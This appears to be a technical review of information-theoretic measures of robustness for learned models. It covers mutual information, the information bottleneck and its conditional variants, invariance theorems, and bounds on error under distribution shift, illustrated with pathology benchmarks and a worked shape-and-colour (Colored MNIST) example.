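# Information-theoretic measures of robustness for learned models: invariance, sufficiency and accuracy under distribution shift

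## Representations, nuisances and shift: the quantities involved

A learned model, such as a neural network that classifies medical images, turns each input into an internal encoding, or *representation*, and computes its answer from that. The representation is usually a long list of numbers, such as the activations of the network's last hidden layer. It can carry information about what the model should predict, but also about things that should not affect the answer, such as the make of the scanner. Information-theoretic measures of robustness express both kinds of information in bits, and researchers compute them in the hope of judging how a model will perform on data unlike its training data.

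Accuracy on familiar data is often a poor guide to accuracy under distribution shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic changes between training and use, trained an image network to decide whether the centre of a small patch of lymph-node tissue contained tumour. They used 302,436 patches from three Dutch hospitals. Half the patches had tumour at the centre, so guessing scores 50%. The network averaged 93.2% on other patches from the same slides and 70.3% at a hospital absent from its training data. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the benchmark and reported 96.6% at the training hospitals, against 78.7% and 67.3% at two others.

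Harder patches do not fully explain the drop in accuracy at the new hospital. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the remaining nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Earlier work on these slides had traced most of the variation between hospitals to staining, the dyeing of tissue before it is photographed. The drop is closer to a bad case than a typical one, because the researchers chose the test hospital for looking most unlike the rest. Accuracy there also varied widely among ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, and the researchers could not reliably pick out the good ones from the training and validation data. Could they have foreseen the poor accuracy from a number computed on the representation?

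Pathology representations contain information about which hospital an image came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten encoders, which are networks pre-trained on large collections of tissue images so that others can build classifiers on their representations. They fitted a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from the representation. With one encoder, Phikon-v2, a probe identified the right medical centre out of five 99.3% of the time and the right cancer type out of five 83% of the time. They also classified images by their nearest neighbours. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest neighbours that gave the wrong cancer type came from the same centre as the image being classified, compared with 20% expected by chance.

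Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested whether a score computed from an encoder's representation predicts loss of performance. For each image, the score compares the distance to the nearest images with the same diagnosis from other centres with the distance to the nearest images with a different diagnosis from the same centre. They then trained probes on data in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, and recorded how much performance each of 20 encoders lost. Encoders with better scores lost less. The rank correlation across three benchmarks was 0.88 to 0.93 when the test images came from centres in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 for unseen centres. The score can therefore help to rank encoders before any tumour classifier has been trained. It is a ratio of distances rather than a measure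 of information, and it requires a record of which centre each image came from. On the lymph-node images, the accuracy with which a simple probe could recover the centre gave almost the same ranking of encoders (rank correlation −0.94 with the score). That accuracy is close to a measure of how much information the representation carries about the centre, which is an exactly defined quantity.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

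The basic quantity is Shannon entropy, the uncertainty in a variable A, measured in bits:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ [1/p(a)]

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives the entropy formula by counting messages. A long message of N symbols drawn from A's distribution is almost certain to be one of about 2^(N·H(A)) messages, so H(A) bits per symbol are enough to write it down.

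Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once B is known: H(A|B) = H(A,B) − H(B). Mutual information is the amount that knowing B removed:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

Witten explains mutual information with an example in which Alice dictates letters to Bob over a bad telephone line. If A is the letter she sends and B is what Bob hears, H(A) is the average information in each letter, H(A|B) is the average information Bob still lacks after listening, and the mutual information I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) is the average information he receives. Mutual information is symmetric in A and B, never negative, and zero exactly when A and B are independent. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it captures any form of dependence.

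Conditional mutual information asks the same question when a third variable W is already known:

I(A;B|W) = H(A|W) − H(A|B,W)

Conditioning on a third variable can lower or raise the mutual information between two others. If A and B are independent fair coin tosses and W records whether they agree, then I(A;B) = 0 but I(A;B|W) = 1 bit, because anyone who knows W can deduce one toss from the other. The chain rule, I(A;B,W) = I(A;W) + I(A;B|W), relates conditional and unconditional information, and most of the arguments below use it.

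The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a believed distribution Q is from the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)]

The KL divergence D is zero only when P and Q are the same. Someone who believes Q while P is true will, after N observations, judge that what they saw had a probability of roughly 2^(−N·D), so they will eventually have to give up Q. The divergence depends on which distribution is true and which is believed. It is 0.531 bits per toss if someone believes a coin is fair when it lands heads 90% of the time, and 0.737 bits if they believe it lands heads 90% of the time when it is fair. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of A and B to the distribution they would have if they were independent.

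One inequality connects all this to learned models. A model computes its representation Z from the input X alone, possibly with some added randomness, so the label Y can influence Z only through X. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, write this as a chain Y → X → Z. For any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

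Processing the input X into a representation Z cannot add information about the label Y, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). By the chain rule, the difference I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y|Z), the information X provides about the label once Z is known. The same inequality holds for the hospital or the dye, so a representation cannot contain more information about them than the image does.

### Five properties of a representation

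A *nuisance* N is a property of the input that should not affect the prediction. Achille and Soatto use a stricter definition, which also requires N to be independent of the label, I(Y;N) = 0, as the rotation of a photograph usually is. But many troublesome nuisances do depend on the label. If one hospital sends mostly malignant samples, its staining predicts malignancy in the training data but not elsewhere. Such a nuisance is called a *shortcut*. The *environment* E is the source or condition a data point comes from, here the hospital. Five properties can be defined exactly in terms of X, Y, Z, N and E.

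| Property | Condition | In words | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) | Z keeps everything X says about the label | |
| Minimality | I(Z;X) is the smallest possible for a sufficient Z | Z keeps nothing it could drop without losing label information | |
| Marginal invariance | I(Z;N) = 0 or I(Z;E) = 0 | Z says nothing about the nuisance or environment | Independence, statistical parity |
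| Conditional invariance | I(Z;N\|Y) = 0 or I(Z;E\|Y) = 0 | Z says nothing about the nuisance or environment to someone who knows the label | Separation, equalized odds |
| Predictive stability | I(Y;E\|Z) = 0 | The label depends on Z in the same way in every environment | "Sufficiency", "invariance" |

Achille and Soatto use "sufficient" for the property in the first row, following statistics. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, follow the literature on fair classification and use "sufficiency criterion" for the condition in the last row, I(Y;E|Z) = 0. A representation can meet either condition while failing the other. From here on, sufficiency means the property in the first row. "Invariant" also has more than one meaning. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, call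 a representation invariant if a single predictor built on it is the best possible one in every environment. They show that, for the usual loss functions, this is equivalent to the average label given Z being equal across environments wherever the environments overlap. With a two-valued label, this is the same as predictive stability.

The three properties that involve E are not independent of one another. Expanding I(Z,Y;E) by the chain rule in both orders gives

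I(Z;E|Y) + I(Y;E) = I(Z;E) + I(Y;E|Z)

If each label has the same frequency in every environment, so that I(Y;E) = 0, a representation is conditionally invariant to the environment exactly when it is both marginally invariant and predictively stable. The tumour benchmark keeps label frequencies the same across environments by balancing its classes. When label frequencies differ between environments, a conditionally invariant representation cannot be both marginally invariant and predictively stable.

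### Covariate shift and concept shift

The same chain rule splits a change of distribution into two parts. Federici and colleagues introduce a variable that records whether a data point belongs to the training or the test distribution. Writing E for it,

I(X,Y;E) = I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X)

The first term is *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of inputs. The second is *concept shift*, a change in how the label depends on the input. A new dye produces only covariate shift if it alters the images but any given image still warrants the same diagnosis.

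Concept shift can also be measured on the representation, as I(Y;E|Z), and may be larger or smaller there than on the raw input. Federici and colleagues give an example with a two-part input in which dropping one part removes the concept shift and dropping the other increases it. Whether discarding information helps therefore depends on which information is discarded.

### Shape and colour: a worked example

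Every one of these quantities can be computed in a small example with known probabilities, but rarely for a real network, where mutual information is hard to estimate. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input consists of two bits, shape S and colour C, which are independent given the label. Shape is a modest but dependable clue that matches the label 75% of the time in both training and test. Colour is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time at test.

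The numbers come from Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) using images of handwritten digits. They labelled each digit by whether it was below five and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then tinted the images red or green so that the tint mismatched the label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% at test. Kamath and colleagues later reduced the test to two input bits, which is the version used here.

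On the training data, shape leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label, the entropy of a 75/25 coin, so I(Y;S) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Colour leaves 0.469 bits, so I(Y;C) = 0.531 bits. Together they provide less information about the label than the sum of these two values, because their information partly overlaps. Shape and colour agree with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, which gives H(S,C) = 1 + 0.881 = 1.881 bits. Given the label, they are independent, so H(S,C|Y) = 0.811 + 0.469 = 1.280 bits. Subtracting this from H(S,C) gives I(Y;S,C) = 0.601 bits.

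| Shape, colour | Share of training data | Chance that Y = 1, training | Chance that Y = 1, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 35% | 96.4% | 25.0% |
| 0, 1 | 15% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| 1, 0 | 15% | 25.0% | 96.4% |
| 0, 0 | 35% | 3.6% | 75.0% |

In every row of the training column, the label that matches the colour is more likely. The best training predictor therefore follows colour and is right 90% of the time. Shape adds 0.070 bits to what colour provides, but this information changes only the predictor's confidence, not its prediction. At test the same rule is right 10% of the time. A predictor that uses shape alone is right 75% of the time in both training and test. Kamath and colleagues find the same reversal when they train on both of the original environments together. The standard predictor is wrong 90% of the time after the flip, and its squared error is 0.985, well above the 0.5 from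 always predicting zero.

The mutual information between colour and label is 0.531 bits at test, the same as in training. A clue that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten, provided you know which kind it is. I(Z;Y), measured separately in each environment, can therefore stay constant while accuracy collapses. The KL divergence does capture the harm: a predictor that keeps using the training probabilities for colour incurs 2.54 extra bits of log loss per example at test.

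The next table compares four possible representations. The fourth records only whether shape and colour agree. The first three information columns refer to the training data. In the remaining columns, E indicates whether a point comes from training or test, with equal weight on each.

| Z | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;C) | I(Z;C\|Y) | I(Z;E) | I(Z;E\|Y) | I(Y;E\|Z) | Accuracy, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
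| S | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% → 75% |
| C | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 90% → 10% |
| (S, C) | 0.601 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.119 | 0.531 | 0.412 | 90% → 10% |
| S and C agree? | 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 | 50% → 50% |

The representation Z = S is computed from shape alone, yet it carries 0.119 bits about colour because shape and colour are both correlated with the label. Requiring marginal invariance to colour would therefore rule out the only representation here that stays useful under the shift, and could allow the fourth, which is useless. Conditioning on the label removes the indirect link between shape and colour, so I(S;C|Y) = 0.

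Z = S is also not sufficient on the training data, where it keeps only 0.189 of the 0.601 bits available. Only the full pair is sufficient, because the four combinations of shape and colour give four different probabilities for the label, and a sufficient representation has to keep all four apart. Requiring minimality therefore does not remove the colour. If the images also varied in stroke thickness, independently of shape, colour and label, a minimal sufficient representation would drop the thickness and keep the colour. The claim that minimality brings invariance applies to nuisances like thickness, which are independent of the label.

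Z = C poses the opposite danger: it is a pure shortcut, but it passes a test of marginal invariance to the environment because the two colours are equally common in training and at test, so I(C;E) = 0. The link between colour and label does change, and the conditional measure and predictive stability both detect this, at 0.531 bits each. For the whole input, the shift consists of 0.119 bits of covariate shift and 0.412 bits of concept shift. The covariate shift arises because shape and colour agree 70% of the time in training and 30% at test. Dropping the colour reduces the concept shift to zero, while dropping the shape raises it to 0.531 bits. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of Colored MNIST in which the label depends on the input in the same way in every environment, so only covariate shift remains.

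All the columns that involve E use the test distribution, which is unavailable at training time. With a single training environment, the probabilities don't identify colour as the shortcut, because swapping the names of the two features leaves the calculations unchanged. Someone has to specify which feature is the nuisance or supply data from more than one environment. The original test used two training environments, with colour wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The instability of colour, I(Y;E|C), is 0.014 bits between those two environments in equal shares, compared with 0.531 bits between training and test in the worked example. Anyone trying to predict the failure from the training environments would have to detect the smaller value.

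## Theory: when keeping less information gives invariance

Measuring how far a model depends on a shortcut or an environment requires a record of that shortcut or environment. One body of theory avoids this requirement by starting from the fewest bits about the input that a representation needs to predict the label. Under certain conditions, the number of bits a representation keeps above that minimum is an upper limit on the information it can carry about any nuisance, including nuisances that nobody has thought of.

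### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines a detail of a signal X as relevant to the extent that it provides information about a second variable Y. In one of the paper's examples, a transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave but loses no information about the words. The standard theory of lossy compression cannot find the transcript unless someone first specifies which distortions matter. In the bottleneck method, the choice of Y determines which ones matter. When Y is the transcript, the code can discard most of the information about how the speaker's voice sounds, but when Y is the speaker's identity, it should keep that information.

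In the form that Achille and Soatto use, the information bottleneck is the representation Z that minimises

H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X)

The first term rewards keeping label information, and the second penalises everything Z keeps about the input, relevant or not. With weight β on the second term, keeping one more bit about the input improves the objective only if it removes more than β bits of uncertainty about the label. By the data processing inequality, a bit about the input can never remove more than one bit of uncertainty about the label, so a constant representation is optimal when β is 1 or above. As β approaches zero, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient representation. Tishby and colleagues attached β to the label term instead, minimising I(Z;X) − βI(Z;Y). The two versions agree if one β is the reciprocal of the other. From here on, β is the weight on I(Z;X).

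The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) justifies trading the two terms off, rather than requiring a minimal sufficient representation, on the grounds that most distributions lack an exact minimal sufficient statistic. Strictly, the list of label probabilities for a given input is always such a statistic, but it compresses almost nothing if nearly every input has its own probabilities.

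Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the solution. With the divergence in natural-log units,

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp[−D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)) / β]

An input x is likely to receive the code z if the label probabilities given x are close to those given z. The bottleneck therefore merges inputs that have similar label distributions in the data, however different the inputs look. The solution is formal, since p(y|z) itself depends on which inputs share a code. It also assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, and it does not involve any other distribution on which the model might later be used.

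### From minimality to invariance

Achille and Soatto connected this kind of compression to invariance. Their proof relies on defining a nuisance N as a variable that carries no information about the label Y, I(Y;N) = 0. They reject a looser definition, under which N only has to add nothing about the label once the input X is known, I(Y;N|X) = 0. In many datasets the image determines the label completely, so every variable would count as a nuisance under that definition.

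They prove that if the label is discrete, one can always write the input as X = f(Y,N), where f is a deterministic function and N is independent of Y. When the input is a single number, N can be uniform between 0 and 1, with X the N-quantile of the distribution of inputs with label Y. An input with many components can be encoded as a single number, so the same construction applies. The resulting N combines every way in which inputs with the same label differ, so it rarely corresponds to a named factor such as rotation or lighting.

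Their main inequality takes three steps. Z depends on the label and the nuisance only through the input, so the data processing inequality and the chain rule give

I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N) = I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X)

Because Y and N are independent, H(Y|N) = H(Y). Extra knowledge cannot raise uncertainty on average, so

I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y)

Putting the two lines together gives I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). If Z is sufficient, then I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and the result is

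I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side does not depend on N. It is the information Z carries about the input minus the information the task requires, and it limits how much information Z can carry about any nuisance. Anyone who could measure this difference could therefore bound the representation's dependence on rotation, lighting or lens dirt without annotating images for any of them.

For the all-inclusive nuisance N in X = f(Y,N), Achille and Soatto show that the two sides of the inequality differ by a residual ε between zero and H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. If the input determines the label, ε is zero, and a sufficient representation is invariant exactly when it is minimal. One example is a representation equal to the label, which is sufficient, has no surplus, and is invariant to every nuisance.

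The residual need not be small when labels are noisy. In the training distribution of the shape-and-colour example, let N record whether shape S and colour C each match the label. Each match is as frequent for one label as for the other, so N is independent of Y, and together N and Y determine the input. The representation Z = (S,C) is minimal and sufficient, yet it carries I(Z;N) = 0.881 bits about this nuisance. Its surplus is 1.881 − 0.601 = 1.280 bits, so the residual is 0.399 bits, which equals H(Y|X). Achille and Soatto regard the residual as generally negligible because H(Y|X) is zero or far smaller than I(Z;X) in the usual image datasets.

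A more practical worry is that the surplus can be too large for the inequality to restrict nuisance information. In the tumour benchmark, with its balanced classes, the hospital counts as a nuisance by this definition. With three training hospitals, a representation can carry at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits about an image's hospital. If the image determines the diagnosis, the task needs 1 bit. The inequality therefore restricts hospital information only when the representation keeps fewer than 2.585 bits about the image. A representation that keeps 50 bits could identify the hospital every time without violating the inequality. In a deterministic network with continuous activations, I(Z;X) can be infinite.

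### Noisy layers and information in the weights

Two further results concern the architecture of a network. Suppose the input passes through one layer Z₁ and then another, Z₂, and that the connection between them is narrow or noisy. Pooling, which merges neighbouring activations, narrows it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, adds noise. If Z₂ is still sufficient, Achille and Soatto show that for every nuisance

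I(Z₂;N) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂) − I(X;Y)

A narrower connection leaves less room for nuisances. Achille and Soatto also show that the last layer in a stack is the least sensitive to nuisances, provided it is sufficient for the label. This follows from the data processing inequality, which guarantees that later layers carry no more nuisance information than earlier ones, though they may carry the same amount. Sufficiency must be required separately because the same inequality applies to information about the label. Depth can remove information of any kind, and only successful training keeps the useful part, which Achille and Soatto note becomes harder as networks grow. The result also requires each layer to depend on the input only through the layer before it. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer, violate this condition between single layers, but it still holds between whole blocks.

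These results assume that something limits I(Z;X), and Achille and Soatto look for that limit in the weights. They write I(w;D) for the information that the trained weights w carry about the training set D. Learning the true relation between inputs and labels takes a bounded number of bits, whereas memorising the labels takes more bits as the training set grows. Adding a multiple of I(w;D) to the training loss therefore discourages memorising.

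The link from weights to representation is exact enough to calculate for a single linear layer, Z = WX. Random log-normal noise multiplies each weight, and a larger noise level α means that the weights hold less information. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the components of the input are uncorrelated, and their distributions do not have very heavy tails, then

g(α) ≤ [I(Z;X) + TC(Z)] / dim(Z) ≤ g(α) + c, with g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α))

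The total correlation, TC(Z), measures how far the units of Z are from being independent, and dim(Z) is the number of units. The constant c is at most 1 and shrinks as the input gets larger. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 lowers g from 2.31 to 0.23 nats per unit (a nat is 1.44 bits). Reducing the information in the weights therefore reduces the information in the activations, and so the surplus available to nuisances.

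With several layers, the guarantee is much looser. The bound on I(Z;X) becomes the smallest value of dim(Z_k)[g(α_k) + 1] over the layers before Z. Since g is never negative, the bound cannot fall below the number of units in the narrowest of those layers. If that layer has 100 units, the bound is at least 100 nats, or 144 bits, while a ten-way label carries at most 3.3 bits. The absolute value of the information in the weights is also arbitrary, because the prior that Achille and Soatto assume for the weights does not sum to one and leaves an undetermined constant. Their theory therefore supports the claim that reducing the information in the weights tends to remove nuisance information from the representation, but it cannot certify that a given network is invariant. Their measurements on partly covered digits were consistent with this tendency.

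Most practitioners add neither this penalty nor this noise. For ordinary training, Achille and Soatto rely on earlier work by Chaudhari and Soatto, who found that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, has a built-in bias of a similar form under certain conditions. Achille and Soatto also show that weights at flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, contain little information about the training data because they can be stored at low precision, though weights that contain little information need not be at a flat minimum.

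### A copy of the input is also sufficient

Ordinary training may not produce a minimal representation, and a test of sufficiency alone will not reveal this, because a copy of the input is always sufficient. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) show how such a test can mislead when it is used to judge whether a network encodes its uncertainty as a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the quantity it is estimating. Orhan and Ma had earlier trained a network to estimate a stimulus from two noisy cues, frozen its hidden layer, and built that layer into a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which suggested that the frozen layer encoded the posterior.

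Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" layer, which passes the two cues through unchanged, would produce the same performance, since a flexible enough decoder can compute the posterior from the raw cues. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore train two probes on the hidden layer, one to recover the posterior and one to reconstruct the inputs. If the layer has computed the posterior and discarded other information about the inputs, the posterior probe should succeed and the input probe should fail.

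The trained networks did not pass the test. In two tasks with fixed stimuli, cue combination and adding two hidden quantities, the posterior could be decoded reasonably well from their hidden layers, but those layers had compressed the inputs hardly more than the copycat had. Recurrent networks that tracked a changing quantity discarded some of their older inputs, but much less than an optimal filter would. Cutting the recurrent layer to five units did not change this result.

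This result is evidence against expecting minimality to arise without being enforced. It is hard to attribute to weak probes, because successfully reconstructing the input shows that the information is there. However, the networks were small and had no noise in their weights, so they fall outside the assumptions of Achille and Soatto's layer results. Kalburge and Lengyel also allow for a weaker kind of good code, in which irrelevant information survives but a simple linear readout can ignore it. A classifier built on such a code could ignore a nuisance that a probe recovers easily, so minimality is only one way to make a predictor invariant to nuisances.

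### Why the theorem does not cover shortcuts

Colour in the shape-and-colour example shares 0.531 bits with the label, so it is not a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition, and their inequality can fail for it. The version that does not require sufficiency is I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). If Z = C and colour takes the place of N, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits. The inequality fails because its proof uses the independence of N and Y to show that I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y), which is 0.531 bits here. I(Z;Y|C) is zero, since Z gives no further information about the label once colour is known.

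Achille and Soatto motivate invariance as a protection against spurious correlations between nuisances and labels in the training set. Their definition of a nuisance excludes any variable that is correlated with the label in the distribution from which the data come, so these spurious correlations can arise only by chance in a finite sample.

Compression can even select the shortcut. The table gives the relevant quantities on the training distribution, in bits.

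| Z | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | I(Z;X\|Y) | Bottleneck objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0.189 | 1 | 0.811 | 0.811 + β |
| C | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 + β |
| (S, C) | 0.601 | 1.881 | 1.280 | 0.399 + 1.881β |

Of these four, the pair has the lowest objective when β is below 0.079, colour alone when β is between 0.079 and 0.531, and the constant when β is above 0.531. Shape alone is not best at any β. Increasing β therefore removes shape, the dependable feature, first and leaves the colour predictor, whose accuracy collapses at test. Adding noise to the encoder does not help, because any encoder that uses only shape has a counterpart that uses colour in the same way, keeps just as many bits about the input, and provides more information about the label.

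The preference arises because the solution distinguishes inputs only by their label probabilities. These are 96.4% and 75% for the two inputs with colour 1, and 96.4% and 25% for the two with shape 1. Inputs of the same colour have closer probabilities, so they merge first.

Federici and colleagues point out that the bottleneck "blindly discards data-features" because it uses no information about environments. If the whole input contains concept shift, a representation can remove that shift only by discarding some of the information that predicts the label in training. But discarding the wrong part, here the shape, makes the shift larger.

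Assuming sufficiency at test time does not fix the argument either. Achille and Soatto remark that they never explicitly assume that training and test data share a distribution, only that the representation is sufficient. But in the example, the pair (S,C) is sufficient in both distributions, and the predictor trained on it still fails at test time.

### Penalising information within each class

A natural response is to stop charging for information about the label and charge only for the rest. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposes minimising

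I(Z;X|Y) − γ I(Z;Y)

The conditional term is the information Z contains about the input beyond what the label gives. In a set of tumour images, this is whatever Z retains that distinguishes one malignant patch from another. Because Z depends on Y only through X, the term equals I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). In Fischer's ideal, I(Z;X), I(Z;Y) and I(X;Y) are equal, so the representation holds all the input's information about the label and nothing else. This is attainable if the input determines the label, but generally not otherwise.

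Fischer hypothesizes that several failures of trained models, including vulnerability to deliberately perturbed inputs and poor detection of unfamiliar ones, occur because the models retain too much information about the training data. For perturbed inputs, Fischer presents this as a hypothesis to test by experiment, not as a theorem.

The conditional term I(Z;X|Y) is zero at the ideal point, so its value is the number of superfluous bits that remain, whereas I(Z;X) is hard to interpret without also knowing I(X;Y). Before they use sufficiency, Achille and Soatto show that I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), and the right-hand side equals I(Z;X|Y). Reducing the conditional term therefore limits dependence on every label-independent nuisance N, whether or not Z is sufficient.

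The conditional objective regroups the terms of the information bottleneck, and Fischer shows that the two are equivalent when γ = 1/β − 1, in the convention used here for β. Any difference between trained models comes from the approximations. According to *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), the conditional method compares each encoding with a reference distribution for its own class, while the ordinary method uses a single reference distribution for all classes. The exact conditional objective has the same solutions as the ordinary one, so it can also favour shortcuts. At γ = 1, where lower scores are better, the colour shortcut scores 0.469 − 0.531 = −0.062 and shape scores 0.811 − 0.189 = 0.622.

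Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, extend the conditional approach to groups of labels. Let G be a group that the label determines, such as "any kind of carcinoma", or the label itself. The total then splits exactly:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;G) + I(Z;X|G)

They argue that a penalty on the total information I(Z;X) cannot control how it divides between information about the group and information within groups. In their example, the input consists of two independent fair coins, the group G and a nuisance N. An encoder that keeps only G and an encoder that keeps only N both have I(Z;X) = 1 bit, but the information within groups is 0 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. The example considers only the penalty. A full bottleneck objective would also reward information about the label, which would rule out the encoder that keeps only N.

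Their bound on nuisance information is

I(Z;N|G) ≤ I(Z;X|G)

The bound assumes that a signal and a nuisance N together produce the input, that the signal alone determines the label, and that within each group N affects the representation Z only through the input. Of these conditions, the inequality needs only the last, which holds for any encoder that takes only the input. N need not be independent of the label, so the bound, unlike Achille and Soatto's theorem, covers shortcuts. In the shape-and-colour example with G = Y, it limits how much information Z can carry about colour among inputs with the same label.

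The bound is exact only if Z contains no information about the input beyond the group and the nuisance. Otherwise I(Z;X|G) also includes harmless or useful variation, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it is not a general measure of nuisance information. If the groups are coarser than the labels, I(Z;X|G) includes information that distinguishes the labels within a group, which is needed to predict the label.

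A penalty on within-class information applies to shortcuts but does not target them specifically. Colour carries 0.469 bits within each class and shape carries 0.811, so the penalty falls more heavily on shape. The better a feature tracks the label in training, the less it varies within a class and the smaller its penalty. Zhang and colleagues themselves identify the extreme case, in which a component of the input that the group completely determines adds nothing to I(Z;X|G), however many bits the representation uses to encode it.

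They therefore also penalise I(Z;X). When G is the label and the training loss is H(Y|Z), this adds no new solutions. Both penalties reduce to a combination of I(Z;Y) and I(Z;X|Y), so adding them to the loss again gives an ordinary bottleneck with some value of β. If colour matched the label in every training image, the conditional penalty on colour would be zero, and the penalty on I(Z;X) would be the same for colour as for shape, 1 bit.

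## Theory: what the measures imply for error under shift

The information bottleneck can keep a shortcut and discard the dependable feature, so keeping few bits does not guarantee a small error on new data. Federici and colleagues connect other measures to test error more directly. From here on, T indicates whether a data point comes from the training or the test distribution, and E is a factor, such as the hospital or the year, that influenced which data entered the training set. In the shape-and-colour example, T and E are the same. The total shift is still the sum of covariate shift, now written I(X;T), and concept shift, I(Y;T|X).

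### Concept shift and the two errors

Federici and colleagues measure error as excess log loss: the number of extra bits a model q(y|x) incurs compared with a predictor that knows the true label probabilities in the distribution at hand. Write D_train and D_test for this error in training and at test. For any model,

D_train + D_test ≥ I(Y;T|X) / (1 − α)

where α is the smaller of the two shares when training and test data are pooled. The proof compares the model with the label probabilities in the pooled data. The average of the two errors, weighted by the shares, equals the concept shift plus the divergence of the model from the pooled probabilities. That divergence cannot be negative and neither weight exceeds 1 − α, which gives the bound.

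When training and test data have equal shares, the two errors sum to at least twice the concept shift. In the shape-and-colour example the concept shift is about 0.412 bits, so the minimum sum is 0.8246 bits. The predictor that uses shape alone attains this minimum exactly. Colour predicts opposite labels in training and at test, so its effect cancels out in the pooled data, where the label matches the shape 75% of the time whatever the colour.

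The bound applies to the sum of the training and test errors, so it gives no lower bound on the test error alone. A model fitted to the test distribution would have no test error but a large training error. However, a model with no training error, which is the goal of maximum-likelihood training, must have a test error of at least 0.825 bits. In the example, its test error is 2.047 bits.

Once a representation Z stands between input and prediction, the test error splits into two parts:

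D_test ≤ I_test(X;Y|Z) + D(p_test(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))

The first term is the label information that the encoder discards, measured on test data. The second, which Federici and colleagues call the latent test error, is the classifier's error on what remains. The two sides are equal if the encoder adds no randomness. The table applies this split to the example, with each classifier fitted to the training distribution.

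| Z | Training error | Information lost at test | Latent test error | Test error | Both errors summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0 | 0.412 | 0.825 |
| C | 0.070 | 0.070 | 2.536 | 2.606 | 2.676 |
| (S, C) | 0 | 0 | 2.047 | 2.047 | 2.047 |
| Constant | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0 | 0.601 | 1.202 |

The shape predictor's extra log loss at test comes only from the information its encoder discards. The two predictors that see colour lose little or no information in the encoder, but they assign high probability to the wrong labels at test. Even guessing with a constant prediction gives a lower log loss at test than the predictor trained on the whole input. A good representation discards only as much information as needed for the classifier's probabilities to remain correct at test. Federici and colleagues therefore look for the most informative Z among those with no concept shift,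 I(Y;T|Z) = 0.

Their reason for targeting this quantity is a bound on how wrong the classifier can be. It uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, which lies between 0 and 1 bit. For any code z that occurs in both distributions,

JS(p_test(y|z), q(y|z)) ≤ ( √[I(Y;T|Z=z) / 2α] + √[½ D(p_train(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))] )²

If the label depends on z in the same way in both distributions and the classifier fits the training data, it is also correct on the test data. The colour predictor attains this bound too, with both sides equal to 0.531 bits. Its log loss is much worse than one would expect from that value, because the JS divergence cannot exceed 1 bit while the KL divergence is unbounded. In their appendix, Federici and colleagues convert between the two divergences using a factor that grows with the largest ratio between a label's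 true probability and the probability the classifier gives it.

α is defined as the overall share of the rarer distribution, but the step from mutual information to JS divergence requires the share among points with code z. The guarantee therefore weakens for codes that are common in one distribution and rare in the other, and there is no guarantee for codes that never occur in training.

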